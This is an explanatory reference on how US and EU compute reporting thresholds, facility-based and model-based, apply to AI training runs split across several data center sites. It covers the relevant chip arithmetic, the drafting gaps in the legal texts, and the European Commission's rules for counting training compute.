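# Facility-based and model-based compute reporting thresholds, and training runs split across sites

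## Training compute, clusters and reporting thresholds

A compute reporting threshold is a legal rule requiring someone to notify a government once the computing power behind an AI project passes a fixed amount. "Compute" can mean the machines or the work they do, and lawmakers have set thresholds for both. A facility-based threshold applies when the speed of one cluster, a set of computers networked so that they can work on one task, passes a set limit. A model-based threshold applies when the total computation a developer has used to train one model passes a set limit. US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, had both kinds. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has only a model-based threshold.

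Facility-based and model-based thresholds covered much the same activity when the largest models were all trained in the largest single clusters. They cover different activity when a developer carries out one training run at two or more sites, which this reference calls a split run. Working out how much they differ takes some arithmetic and an understanding of what chips do during training.

### Operations, speed and utilisation

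The basic unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, define training compute as the total number of operations needed to train a model, and they warn against confusing that total with speed, measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. A cluster's rating in FLOP/s would then be like the car's top speed, since it stays the same even when the cluster is idle.

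A legal limit in FLOP/s is ambiguous unless the law specifies the number format and how to count operations. For example, NVIDIA sells its current Blackwell Ultra chip in racks of 72 and advertises 360 petaFLOP/s per rack (one petaFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ operations per second), or 5 petaFLOP/s per chip, for 16-bit numbers, a common format in training. But that figure assumes "sparsity", a hardware shortcut that skips some multiplications by zero and that ordinary training seldom uses. Without sparsity, the cloud company Verda lists the same chip at 2.5 petaFLOP/s. With sparsity and 4-bit numbers, NVIDIA's specification works out to 20 petaFLOP/s per chip, eight times Verda's figure.

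All of these are peak speeds, which a chip would reach only if it never had to wait. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) measures a system by adding up the advertised peak speed of every chip in it, without sparsity. By that measure, 40,000 Blackwell Ultra chips reach 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* gives 4 petaFLOP/s for Rubin, the next generation, so 25,000 Rubin chips would reach the same total.

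Real training runs fall well short of peak, because chips wait for data and hardware breaks. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) mentions interruptions from hardware failures several times an hour. Utilisation is the share of the theoretical peak that a run actually achieves, and it links speed to total:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds of training

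The research group Epoch AI assumes a utilisation of 30% in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*. At that rate, the 40,000-chip cluster performs 3 × 10¹⁹ operations a second on the model, or about 2.6 × 10²⁴ a day. It would reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold, in about four days, and 10²⁶ FLOP, the US order's threshold for most models, in about 39. A cluster a tenth of the size would take ten times as long to reach the same totals. A limit in FLOP/s applies to a cluster's speed, regardless of how long the training run lasts.

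### Why training favoured a single site

The AI models at issue are very large sets of numbers, called parameters, and training repeatedly adjusts those numbers. At each step, the developer's software runs a batch of data through the model and calculates the gradient, which indicates how to change each parameter, and how strongly, to improve the model's predictions. The software then updates the parameters and takes the next batch. A large run may involve more than a million steps.

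Training on one chip would take far too long, so developers divide each batch among many. *Agora* (2026) describes data parallelism, in which many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process their own share of the batch. The groups pool their gradients once per step, so every copy receives the same update and the copies stay identical. A large model is also too big for any one chip's memory, so developers split each copy across the chips in a group, which have to pass intermediate results to one another within every step.

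This makes the network as important as the chips. In *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Microsoft's account of its newest data centers, company executive Mark Russinovich explains that one slow link holds up the entire job while the remaining chips sit idle. The chips also have to exchange a lot of data, since the gradient is about as big as the model. Epoch AI calculates that an enterprise internet connection of 10 gigabits per second, with a delay of 100 milliseconds, could carry the gradients of a model with at most 560 million parameters in under a second. Frontier models are thousands of times larger. Inside a data center, by contrast, each Blackwell Ultra chip has its own network connection of 800 gigabits per second.

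Each kilometre of optical fibre adds a delay of about five microseconds, which more bandwidth cannot remove. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) calls the speed of light "a key bottleneck", and the company built its new data centers on two storeys to shorten the cables.

Conventional training thus assumes a fast network of known layout, chips of one type, and a stable stock of hardware under one operator. These conditions are easiest to meet on a single campus. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, point out that this also suited governments, because a few huge clusters are easier to detect and measure than many small ones. Pilz and colleagues built the same assumption into their statistics by counting a system as one AI supercomputer only if it stands on "a contiguous campus".

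### Why developers now use several sites

The main reason to split a training run across sites is electricity. Pilz and colleagues found that the power needs of leading AI supercomputers doubled every year between 2019 and 2025. The largest in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, drew about 300 megawatts. If the trend continues, the largest in 2030 will need 9 gigawatts, which is the output of nine nuclear reactors and more than any existing industrial facility uses.

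Utilities struggle to deliver this much power to one site. Epoch AI searched for American gas power plants with spare capacity and found about 800 megawatts at the best location. It also reports that requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months to process. Even a site with a large connection may not have all of its power available for training. *PowerScale* (2026), a paper on training across sites, notes that operators often install more hardware than a site can run at full power, so the share of power left for a training run varies with what else the site is running.

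Google was early to split training runs across sites. Its first *Gemini* report (2023) describes training the largest model of that family across multiple data centers, with data parallelism between groups of chips. *Gemini 2.5* describes the same arrangement with several groups of 8,960 chips each. According to Epoch AI, the data centers used for Gemini 2.5 were close together, so a run split across data centers need not span a great distance.

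Microsoft's Atlanta data center began operating in October 2025 with a dedicated fibre network to a sister site in Wisconsin. WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026) reported that the company had finished building the Wisconsin site by June 2026. Microsoft says it built the sites far apart because of land and power, and describes them as jointly supporting one training job, but its announcement does not name a model that they trained together. By November 2026, Google, Cisco and Marvell were also targeting networking across regions, according to Shilov's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (2026).

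Epoch AI estimated that in an extreme case, a 10-gigawatt run split across 23 sites on a 4,800-kilometre fibre network, splitting would lengthen a 100-day run to at most 105 days. Each training step would take nearly five seconds of computing. Signals would cross the network in 24 milliseconds, and with enough fibre the sites could complete the whole exchange of gradients within a quarter of a second. The network would cost about $410 million, under 1% of the cost of building the data centers, not counting chips.

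These figures are for a hypothetical network, and Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single campus as long as they can find enough power for one. More sites mean more permits and more points of failure, and a future training method might need more communication than long-distance links can carry. Still, the calculation is reason to take split runs seriously. They also need less network capacity than they once did, because researchers have developed low-communication training, in which sites exchange updates only occasionally. Kryś and colleagues estimate that this cuts traffic by a factor of a thousand or more.

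A developer may split a training run across sites for reasons unrelated to the law, so a regulator cannot infer from the split alone that anyone wanted to avoid a report.

### Why regulators count compute

Regulators use compute as a proxy for how dangerous a model is because they cannot measure the danger directly, especially before the model exists.

The case for using training compute as a threshold starts from scaling laws, the observation that a model's prediction errors fall as training compute increases. Fewer errors tend to go with greater capability, and a more capable model can do more harm if it is misused or behaves in unintended ways. Compute is less closely linked to practical abilities than to prediction error. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of the language model GPT-3 were very poor at arithmetic until performance jumped at around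 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to how the tests score answers. Either way, compute gives a regulator a rough idea of how capable a model may be, but little idea of which specific tasks it can do.

Compute was probably chosen as the measure for its practical advantages. A developer has to plan how many chips it will use and for how long, so it can estimate the total compute before training starts, and a government can ask for notice at that stage. Heim and Koessler add that an outsider such as a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the developer's trade secrets. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold also spares universities and small firms from reporting.

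They also argue that the measure is hard to cheat, since a developer who cuts compute to stay below the threshold will generally end up with a weaker model. That is a good argument for a threshold based on a model's total training compute, but it does not apply to one based on cluster size. A developer can split the same run across two campuses without weakening the model, and by Epoch AI's figures the split adds only a little time.

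The objections to using compute as a measure of danger are serious, and defenders of the measure concede most of them. Small specialised models can be hazardous. When researchers set MegaSyn, a drug discovery tool, to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it, it produced tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules in under six hours. Developers can also improve a finished model cheaply, and some techniques help as much as a twentyfold increase in training compute would. Better algorithms also keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability. According to research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, this is equivalent to doubling the training budget every nine months.

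*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that the number of models above any fixed compute threshold will grow at an accelerating rate. By contrast, a threshold set at a tenth of the compute of the largest model at the time would catch about 15 models a year, though the forecast's error bars are wide. Epoch AI's figures imply that Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch knew of in late 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or fifty times the EU threshold.

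For these reasons Heim and Koessler want compute to serve only as an "initial filter". Officials would use it to choose which models to examine, and tests of a model's capabilities should then determine which precautions its developer must take. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) assigns compute the same role and concludes that both the US order and the EU Act mainly used it that way. Some false alarms are acceptable at this first stage. Missing a large run is worse because the later tests may then never take place, so it matters whether a split run triggers a report.

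### Facility, run, model, developer

Suppose a company owns the 40,000-chip cluster described above and trains a model on it for 39 days. It uses another 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to generate artificial training data and refine the model. In the same year, it trains three smaller models at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP each. Legislators could attach a threshold to any of four quantities: the facility's capacity (10²⁰ FLOP/s), the compute used in the main run (10²⁶ FLOP), the compute used for the model as a whole (1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP), or the company's total for the year (2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP).

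The choice of quantity also determines who has to report. If the threshold applies to facilities, the duty falls on whoever owns or is building the cluster, which may be a company that rents it out and has no AI models of its own. Heim and Koessler observe that the US order's cluster rule depended on "the mere possession of computing infrastructure". The same machines can run finished models for customers as well as train new ones.

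A rule based on training runs makes the company doing the training responsible for reporting, and can require notice before training begins. It can also cover the cloud provider renting out the chips, which knows how many a customer has rented and for how long, even if it doesn't know what the customer is building. The US order required developers to report planned training of models above its threshold, and also called for cloud companies to report on foreign customers.

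Model-based thresholds require the model's provider to report. Under the EU AI Act, the provider is the company that places the model on the market. A model's total compute can include several runs, and the EU counts synthetic data generation and fine-tuning along with the main training run.

If the law applies a threshold to the total compute a developer uses for training, a company may have to report even though none of its models would pass a threshold alone. Such a law needs to define the company, since a group of affiliates could otherwise divide the total among themselves.

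## Facility-based thresholds: the capacity of a single cluster

The clearest example of a facility-based threshold is in section 4.2(b)(ii) of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023). A computing cluster crossed the threshold if it had a set of machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter" with a combined theoretical maximum speed of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI. The machines also had to be connected, directly or through one another, by data center networking of over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s).

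The order told the Secretary of Commerce to define technical conditions for reporting and keep them up to date. The three conditions above applied only until the Secretary did so. The order bound companies only indirectly, by giving the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence.

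The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) met that deadline two days early. According to a proposed rule it published later that year (Federal Register, 2024), BIS sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing large models or planning to. A company that owned a huge cluster but had no plans for its own model might therefore never have received the survey, although the order covered such a company.

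### Who had to report, and what

The cluster duty applied to companies, individuals and other organisations that "acquire, develop, or possess" a large enough cluster. They had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. They did not have to report what the machines were doing, or for whom.

The order's three verbs, "acquire," "develop" and "possess," overlap. Suppose one company builds a data center, a cloud company fills it with chips, and an AI company rents the whole cluster for two years. The cloud company has clearly acquired the cluster and possesses it. But the builder may also have been "developing" it, and the AI company might also possess it, since it has exclusive use. The order had no rule for choosing among them, so two or three firms could have had to report the same machines, though this is a smaller problem for a regulator than nobody reporting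 them.

The order set a separate threshold for models in section 4.2(b)(i), just before the cluster test. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. This reporting duty fell on companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". The order defined these, in essence, as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are good, or could easily become good, at seriously dangerous tasks, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon.

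These companies had to report far more than a cluster's owner did. They had to describe their current and planned training, say who held the finished model's parameters, and explain how they protected both from theft and tampering. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for a model's flaws and dangerous abilities.

Either threshold was enough to trigger a report. The 39-day run on a 10²⁰ FLOP/s cluster from the previous section would take 78 days on a cluster half that size, and would then meet the model threshold alone. A cloud company that used the larger cluster only to run finished models for its customers would meet the cluster threshold alone. The order required both thresholds to be met only in section 4.2(c)(iii), which concerned cloud providers' foreign customers.

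### How many chips make 10²⁰ FLOP/s

Because the limit was a theoretical maximum, utilisation did not matter. The wording probably also covered chips that a site could not power all at once. *PowerScale* noted that operators do install chips in this way.

When Biden signed the order, the standard chip for training large models was NVIDIA's H100. Its peak speed is 989 teraFLOP/s (0.989 petaFLOP/s) for 16-bit numbers without sparsity. Dividing 10²⁰ by 9.89 × 10¹⁴ gives about 101,000 chips. Other chips and other ways of counting give very different answers:

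| Chip | Number format | Peak speed per chip (petaFLOP/s) | Chips needed for 10²⁰ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16-bit, no sparsity | 0.989 | 101,000 |
| H100 | 8-bit, no sparsity | 1.98 | 51,000 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 16-bit, no sparsity | 2.5 | 40,000 |
| Rubin | 16-bit, no sparsity | 4 | 25,000 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 4-bit, with sparsity | 20 | 5,000 |

The order did not settle which performance figure to use, because it covered "integer or floating-point operations" without specifying a number format or mentioning sparsity. The phrase "for training AI" suggests counting only in formats that developers train with, but those are no longer just 16-bit. In 2024, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek did much of the training of its V3 model in 8-bit numbers.

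The order defined a floating-point operation as any "mathematical operation or assignment" involving floating-point numbers, which left it slightly uncertain what counted as one operation. AI chips mostly multiply two numbers and add the product to a third, which manufacturers count as two operations. Storing the result is arguably an assignment, which would make three.

Within a year, the choice of number format mattered for a real cluster. xAI's Colossus started up in 2024 with 100,000 H100s, giving it a capacity of 9.89 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s in 16-bit numbers, about 1% under the limit. In 8-bit numbers, its capacity was nearly twice the limit.

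The largest sites have since passed the threshold. By March 2025 Colossus had about 200,000 chips and ran at roughly 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. Pilz and colleagues found that the speed of the leading AI supercomputers had been doubling every nine months. If that pace has held, the largest single site in December 2026 runs at about 10²¹ FLOP/s, ten times the order's limit and equal to some 400,000 Blackwell Ultra chips. This figure is an extrapolation, not a measurement. In 2023 the limit was at the top of the range of existing clusters, but on this estimate it would now cover clusters with a tenth of the leader's speed.

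### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

On 11 September 2024, BIS proposed a permanent regulation, which would have become section 702.7 of its rules on industry surveys. It kept the order's general scheme, with one trigger for models (now worded in terms of a "training run") and another for clusters. The cluster definition changed in several ways:

| | Executive order, 2023 | Proposed regulation, 2024 |
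|---|---|---|
| Location | One data center | No condition |
| Network | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Peak speed | 10²⁰ operations per second | More than 10²⁰ operations per second |
| Sparsity | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| A multiplication plus an addition | Not specified | Two operations |

The last two changes removed some of the uncertainty about counting chips. The proposal still did not specify a number format, so a cluster's calculated capacity could differ by a factor of two depending on whether 16-bit or 8-bit numbers were used.

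The removal of co-location is the change that matters most for split runs, and BIS did not explain it. In the preamble, the part of a Federal Register notice in which an agency explains its rule, BIS first describes the thresholds as the ones from the executive order. It then lists the new wording among "proposed updated collection parameters" on which it wanted comments. The change seems to have attracted little notice. The law firm Steptoe (2024) quoted the new definition to its clients without mentioning the removal. Two trade associations discussed the thresholds in comments to BIS but did not mention location. They were CCIA (2024), which represents computer and internet companies, and SIIA, which represents the software industry (*Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models*, 2024).

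The duty to report fell on "covered U.S. persons", defined as American citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under American law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. The definition did not require the cluster to be in the United States. Steptoe pointed out that the definition also did not mention subsidiaries. An American subsidiary would still have counted as an organisation formed under American law, so the gap would have applied to a foreign subsidiary that owned a cluster abroad.

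Notifications were due by email on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October each year, and each had to cover what the company planned for the next six months. The notification could be short. BIS would reply with questions, which the company had 30 days to answer, and the company had seven days to respond to any later request for clarification. A company that had reported once and had nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

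Requiring companies to report planned activities made particular sense for clusters. Because "developing" a cluster was itself reportable, a company would have had to notify BIS up to six months before starting work on one, well before anyone could train a model on it.

The drafting was weaker on BIS's follow-up questions. The topics they "must address" were all about models: training plans, possession of the parameters, red-team results, and safety and reliability. The list omitted a cluster's location and computing power, the two facts that the order specifically required. BIS could have asked about them, because the list was not exhaustive. Still, it would have had to ask a cloud company reporting its first large cluster about models that the company might not have.

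BIS was also unclear about clusters that were already running. The order applied to anyone who would "possess" a cluster, but the proposed regulation would have required reports on "coming into possession" of one, which happens only once. Yet under the preamble, companies would have filed every quarter for as long as they met the reporting requirements. CCIA complained that the duties for a previously reported cluster were unclear and asked that owners be allowed simply to confirm that it was still in operation. SIIA asked whether a cluster in continuous use needed ongoing reports at all. The preamble partly addressed this by allowing a company with no changes since its last report to send a simple notice saying so.

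Both associations also wanted reports once or twice a year instead of quarterly. BIS had estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that reporting would take a total of 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies, that comes to about 333 hours each, which CCIA called a vast underestimate.

### Hard cases: buildings and campuses

Neither text defined "datacenter" or "machine". The proposal defined a large-scale computing cluster only as "a cluster of computing hardware" that met the limits. That is precise enough for ordinary cases, but it is unclear whether two groups of machines count as one cluster when each is below the limit and together they are above it, for example two groups with a peak speed of 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s each.

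If the two groups are in neighbouring buildings on one campus, with fast fibre between them, whether they count as one cluster under the order depends on whether "a single datacenter" means a building or a campus. Companies use the term both ways. Microsoft, for instance, describes its Wisconsin site as one data center, though it has three main buildings. The campus reading fits the rule's purpose better. A few hundred metres of fibre add only a microsecond or two of delay, so two buildings can train a model about as well as one, and on the narrower reading a company could escape the rule by ordering two smaller buildings. The campus reading is probably right, but a company that wanted to avoid reporting could have pointed to the words "physically" and "single", which suggest something tighter than a campus that may cover hundreds of acres. The distinction doesn't matter under the proposal,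 because location played no part in it and the cables between two halls on one campus are clearly data center networking.

If one of the groups were moved to another campus 100 kilometres away, the two would not meet the order's co-location condition, even if the fastest fibre available connected them. Each data center would count separately, and neither would reach the limit.

One strained reading of the order avoids this result. The clause covered a cluster "that has a set of machines" in one data center "and having" the required speed. If "having" refers to the whole cluster rather than the set of machines, the combined speed of both campuses in a two-campus cluster would count, as long as some of the machines were in the same place. But any cluster has some machines in the same place, so the location requirement would exclude nothing.

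The wording causes a different problem if one of the campuses passes the limit alone. If one has 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s and the other has 6 × 10¹⁹, the owner clearly has to report the larger campus. It is less clear whether the "total computing power available" in the cluster includes the smaller one, since the two may well operate as a single cluster. If they do, leaving out the smaller campus would understate the cluster's computing power by more than a quarter.

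### Does long-distance fibre count?

Under the proposed regulation, the two distant campuses form one cluster if the fibre between them is "data center networking". The preamble's version of this definition omits "data center", and "networking" alone would certainly include long-distance fibre. Where an American regulation and its preamble conflict, the regulation prevails, but courts do consult the preamble when a regulation is ambiguous, as this one is.

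Network engineers generally distinguish the network within a data center from the links between data centers, which they call interconnects or wide-area networks. By that usage, the long-distance fibre does not count as data center networking, so the two campuses remain separate clusters. This reading also fits BIS's wording better, since the words "data center" would be unnecessary if every fast link qualified.

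But the narrow reading makes it hard to see why BIS dropped the co-location condition. If only the network inside a data center counts, machines in different data centers can never form one cluster, and removing the condition changes almost nothing. The order is also some evidence for the broad reading, because it required both a single data center and data center networking, and the first requirement would be redundant if the second already implied it.

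The strongest reason to hesitate over the broad reading comes from the word "transitively", which has an ordinary technical purpose. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, hardly any two machines share a cable, and their messages pass through a series of switches. Under a rule that counted only direct connections, no cluster would count as large. The word "transitively" means that if machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, all three belong to the same set, even without a cable from A to C. Under the order, all the machines had to be in one place, so this chain could not extend beyond the data center.

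The proposal set no such boundary. If fast fibre connects campus A to campus B, and B to campus C, then on the broad reading all three are one cluster. This seems right if their owner trains models on all three. However, large cloud companies connect all their regions at far more than 300 Gbit/s, whether or not the machines ever work on the same task. All of such a company's data centers would then count as a single cluster, and the company would report one enormous total. The cluster could even extend into other companies' networks, since big networks also exchange traffic at these speeds, though each company would presumably have to report only the machines in its own possession.

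The broad reading needs a further condition to work properly, such as that the machines be able to train one model together, but the proposal did not contain one. BIS may well have wanted to cover dedicated links between training sites, like the one Microsoft later built between Wisconsin and Atlanta, but its wording covers either too little or too much, depending on the reading.

### What the bandwidth figure measures

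Neither text specified where to measure the 100 or 300 Gbit/s. These figures could refer to the speed of each network port, which is how the industry often describes networking. For example, "400-gig networking" means equipment whose ports run at 400 Gbit/s. Servers with eight H100s usually have eight such ports for traffic between servers, and exceed either limit. Servers with eight A100s, the previous generation, usually have eight ports of 200 Gbit/s. They exceed the order's limit, but exceed the proposal's only if it applies to the combined speed of each server's ports, which is 1,600 Gbit/s. This hardly matters for A100s, because a cluster would need about 320,000 of them to reach the computing capacity threshold. It could matter for other companies' chips with slower networks.

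The differences are larger between sites. A long-distance fibre carries many channels of light at slightly different wavelengths. Suppose 40 channels of 100 Gbit/s each connect the two campuses, totalling 4,000 Gbit/s. That total is well above the figure in the proposal, so the campuses count as connected if the figure applies to the total, but not if it applies to each channel. Under the per-channel reading, an operator could stay outside the rule by using more, slower channels.

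A third reading applies the threshold to the speed at which each machine can communicate with machines at the other campus. With H100s, each campus would have about 7,600 eight-chip servers. If all of them use the fibre at once, each gets around half a gigabit per second, several hundred times less than the required 300 Gbit/s. Meeting that requirement for every server would take more than two million Gbit/s between the campuses. On this reading, practically no pair of distant sites would count as a cluster, so removing the co-location requirement would again have achieved very little.

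The word "transitively" supports testing each link separately, because a chain of connections holds only if every link does. It doesn't settle whether 40 channels between the same two points are one link or 40, or whether to count both directions. A 200 Gbit/s connection carries that much each way, so it fails the proposal's test on the usual one-way count but passes if both directions are counted, for a total of 400 Gbit/s.

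Two sites with only 200 Gbit/s between them, on the usual count, are two clusters under the proposal by any of these measures. Two halls in the same building with a connection that slow would also be two clusters under the proposal, but one under the order. BIS narrowed the definition within a data center by tripling the required connection speed, but it may have widened the definition between data centers by dropping the co-location requirement.

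A slow connection does not necessarily prevent two sites from training a model together. For a model with a trillion parameters and a gradient of two bytes per parameter, the full gradient is 16,000 gigabits, which takes 80 seconds to send at 200 Gbit/s. That is too long for conventional training, where the sites exchange gradients every few seconds. With low-communication training, the sites might exchange an update of that size only once every 500 steps, or about every 42 minutes at five seconds a step. Each 80-second transfer then adds about 3% to the training time, even if all computing stops while it is sent. A limit of 300 Gbit/s therefore does not separate sites that can train together from sites that cannot if they use low-communication methods.

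### Neither text is in force

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which also revoked many other orders. It directed two White House officials to review everything that agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate. Trump confirmed the revocation to Congress that March, in a letter printed with the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). He added that an older national emergency over cyberattacks remained in effect. The revoked order's provisions about cloud providers had relied on that emergency.

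Revoking the order did not automatically withdraw the proposed regulation, but BIS never finalized it. On 20 July 2026, the part on industry surveys in eCFR's *Title 15*, the government's continuously updated edition of the commerce regulations, ended at section 702.6 and did not include the proposed section 702.7. FR Tracker, an unofficial index of federal rules, lists the proposal as the only document in *Docket No. 240905-0231*, so BIS seems not to have formally withdrawn it.

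The legal power behind both texts still exists. BIS based its proposal on the Defense Production Act and on authority that the earlier Executive Order 13603 delegated to the Commerce Department. Trump's list of revocations did not include that order, and section 702.4 still contains the general duty to answer the department's industry surveys. Commerce could therefore send cluster owners another mandatory survey without a new act of Congress, but it would again have to decide whether two sites are one cluster.

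## Model-based thresholds: the total compute used to train a model

Article 51(2) of the EU's AI Act sets a threshold for the "cumulative amount of computation" used to train a general-purpose AI model. If the total is greater than 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That makes it a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", and under Article 52 its provider has to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Act has no threshold for clusters, so nobody applying it has to decide whether two sites are one cluster.

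Both articles still have their original 2024 wording. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended much of the Act in July 2026, but it contains no changes between Article 50 and Article 56. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also shows no change to either article.

### What the presumption does

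The legal test is capability, and training compute is used as a proxy for it unless the provider can show otherwise. A provider whose model has systemic risk must test it, including with adversarial attacks, and assess and reduce the risks it poses. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its "physical infrastructure" against cyberattack. The cybersecurity duty extends to the sites where the model is kept, but only once the model has systemic risk.

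The details are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025 and adopted in final form that November as C(2025) 7719. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a provider that counts compute differently risks enforcement action.

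Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. There are exceptions both ways. A model that only plays chess or forecasts the weather is not general-purpose, however much compute its training took, so the 10²⁵ FLOP rule cannot apply to it.

Under the guidelines, only two events trigger a notification: a model's total training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP, or someone heavily modifies a model that already has high-impact capabilities. Article 52 is broader. It requires notification whenever a model has high-impact capabilities, which could include an unusually efficient model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The guidelines omit that case, probably because the Commission had not yet specified the tests and benchmarks for measuring such capabilities directly.

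### Notice before training ends

The provider must notify the European Commission "without delay", and no later than two weeks after the model meets the requirement or it becomes known that the model will meet it. The two weeks usually run from the second of these dates, because the Commission expects developers to estimate the total compute before the main training run begins and to notify it within two weeks if the estimate is above 10²⁵ FLOP.

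If the two weeks began only when the total passed 10²⁵ FLOP, the notice would often arrive too late to be useful. The 40,000-chip cluster described earlier would reach that total in about four days, and about 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP after another two weeks.

A provider whose estimate is below the threshold still has to track its compute during training and afterwards. The guidelines treat everything the provider does to a model once the main training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle, even after release. A company that releases a model at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and keeps training it may therefore have to notify months after release.

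The notification can be short, but it should give the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and explain how the provider estimated it. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers submit it through an online platform called EU SEND. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

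Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, but Article 52 may require notice before training is finished. The guidelines call for early notice despite this exclusion, at least when the provider plans to sell or release the model in the EU.

A company that used a model only for its own research outside the EU would probably have no duty to notify, however much compute it used for training, because it would not have placed the model on the EU market. The European Commission does treat some internal use as placing a model on the market, for example where the model is essential to a service that the company provides to others. The US order's cluster rule had no such gap, since the duty to report the machines did not depend on what happened to any model.

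### Contesting the presumption, and designation below the threshold

A provider can argue in its notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The European Commission puts the burden of proof on the provider and asks for evidence such as benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is not finished. The provider cannot base its argument on safeguards, because a model that is dangerous without them has systemic risk, and the safeguards are part of how the provider meets its duties.

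A provider's most promising argument is that its model is not among the most advanced. Under the guidelines, the bar for "high-impact capabilities" is not fixed and is expected to rise as models improve. A model trained today with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP has used about a fortieth of the compute that Epoch AI's figures imply for Grok 4, released in 2025. Its provider would seem to have a good case, especially as the Commission also considers how far a model's total exceeds the threshold.

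The provider's duties apply from the moment the model meets the threshold, even while the provider is arguing its case, and end only when the Commission tells the provider that it has accepted the arguments. If the facts later change substantially, the provider has to notify the Commission again. The fixed threshold may cover many ordinary models as compute grows, but the chance to argue for release makes it less harsh than a compute limit alone would be. The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without a full legislative revision of the Act.

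The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk when its total training compute is below 10²⁵ FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria, in Annex XIII, include compute as well as factors such as the number of parameters and how many businesses use the model. The provider's duties then start when the Commission informs it of the decision. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

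Another kind of designation covers providers that should have notified the Commission but did not. The duties apply retroactively from when the model first met the condition, and the Commission may fine the provider. The Commission can use either power only if it learns about the model some other way.

### What counts towards 10²⁵ FLOP

The Act's articles do not define "cumulative". Under Recital 111, in the explanatory introduction, the total includes computation for activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Pre-training is the long main run on a very large dataset. Synthetic data is AI-generated training material. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts the pre-trained model, for instance to follow instructions.

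The annex to the guidelines turns this into a general rule, under which a provider should count all compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". The European Commission gives examples on both sides of the line instead of a complete list, because training methods change quickly. Here is how the rule would apply to an imaginary model:

| Activity | Compute (FLOP) | Counts? |
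|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8.0 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, of which the developer keeps a tenth | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | Yes, all of it |
| Experiments that taught staff better training methods | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Safety tests on the finished model | 0.3 × 10²⁴ | No |

The developer has used 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP in all, of which 1.02 × 10²⁵ counts, just enough to require a notification. Without the discarded data, the compute that counts would be 9.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and no notification would be required. The guidelines include the discarded data because the developer had to generate all the samples to select the best ones. Including it could matter a great deal for reinforcement learning, a kind of fine-tuning in which a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from how well they score. Those attempts look very much like private synthetic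 data, though the guidelines do not discuss them separately.

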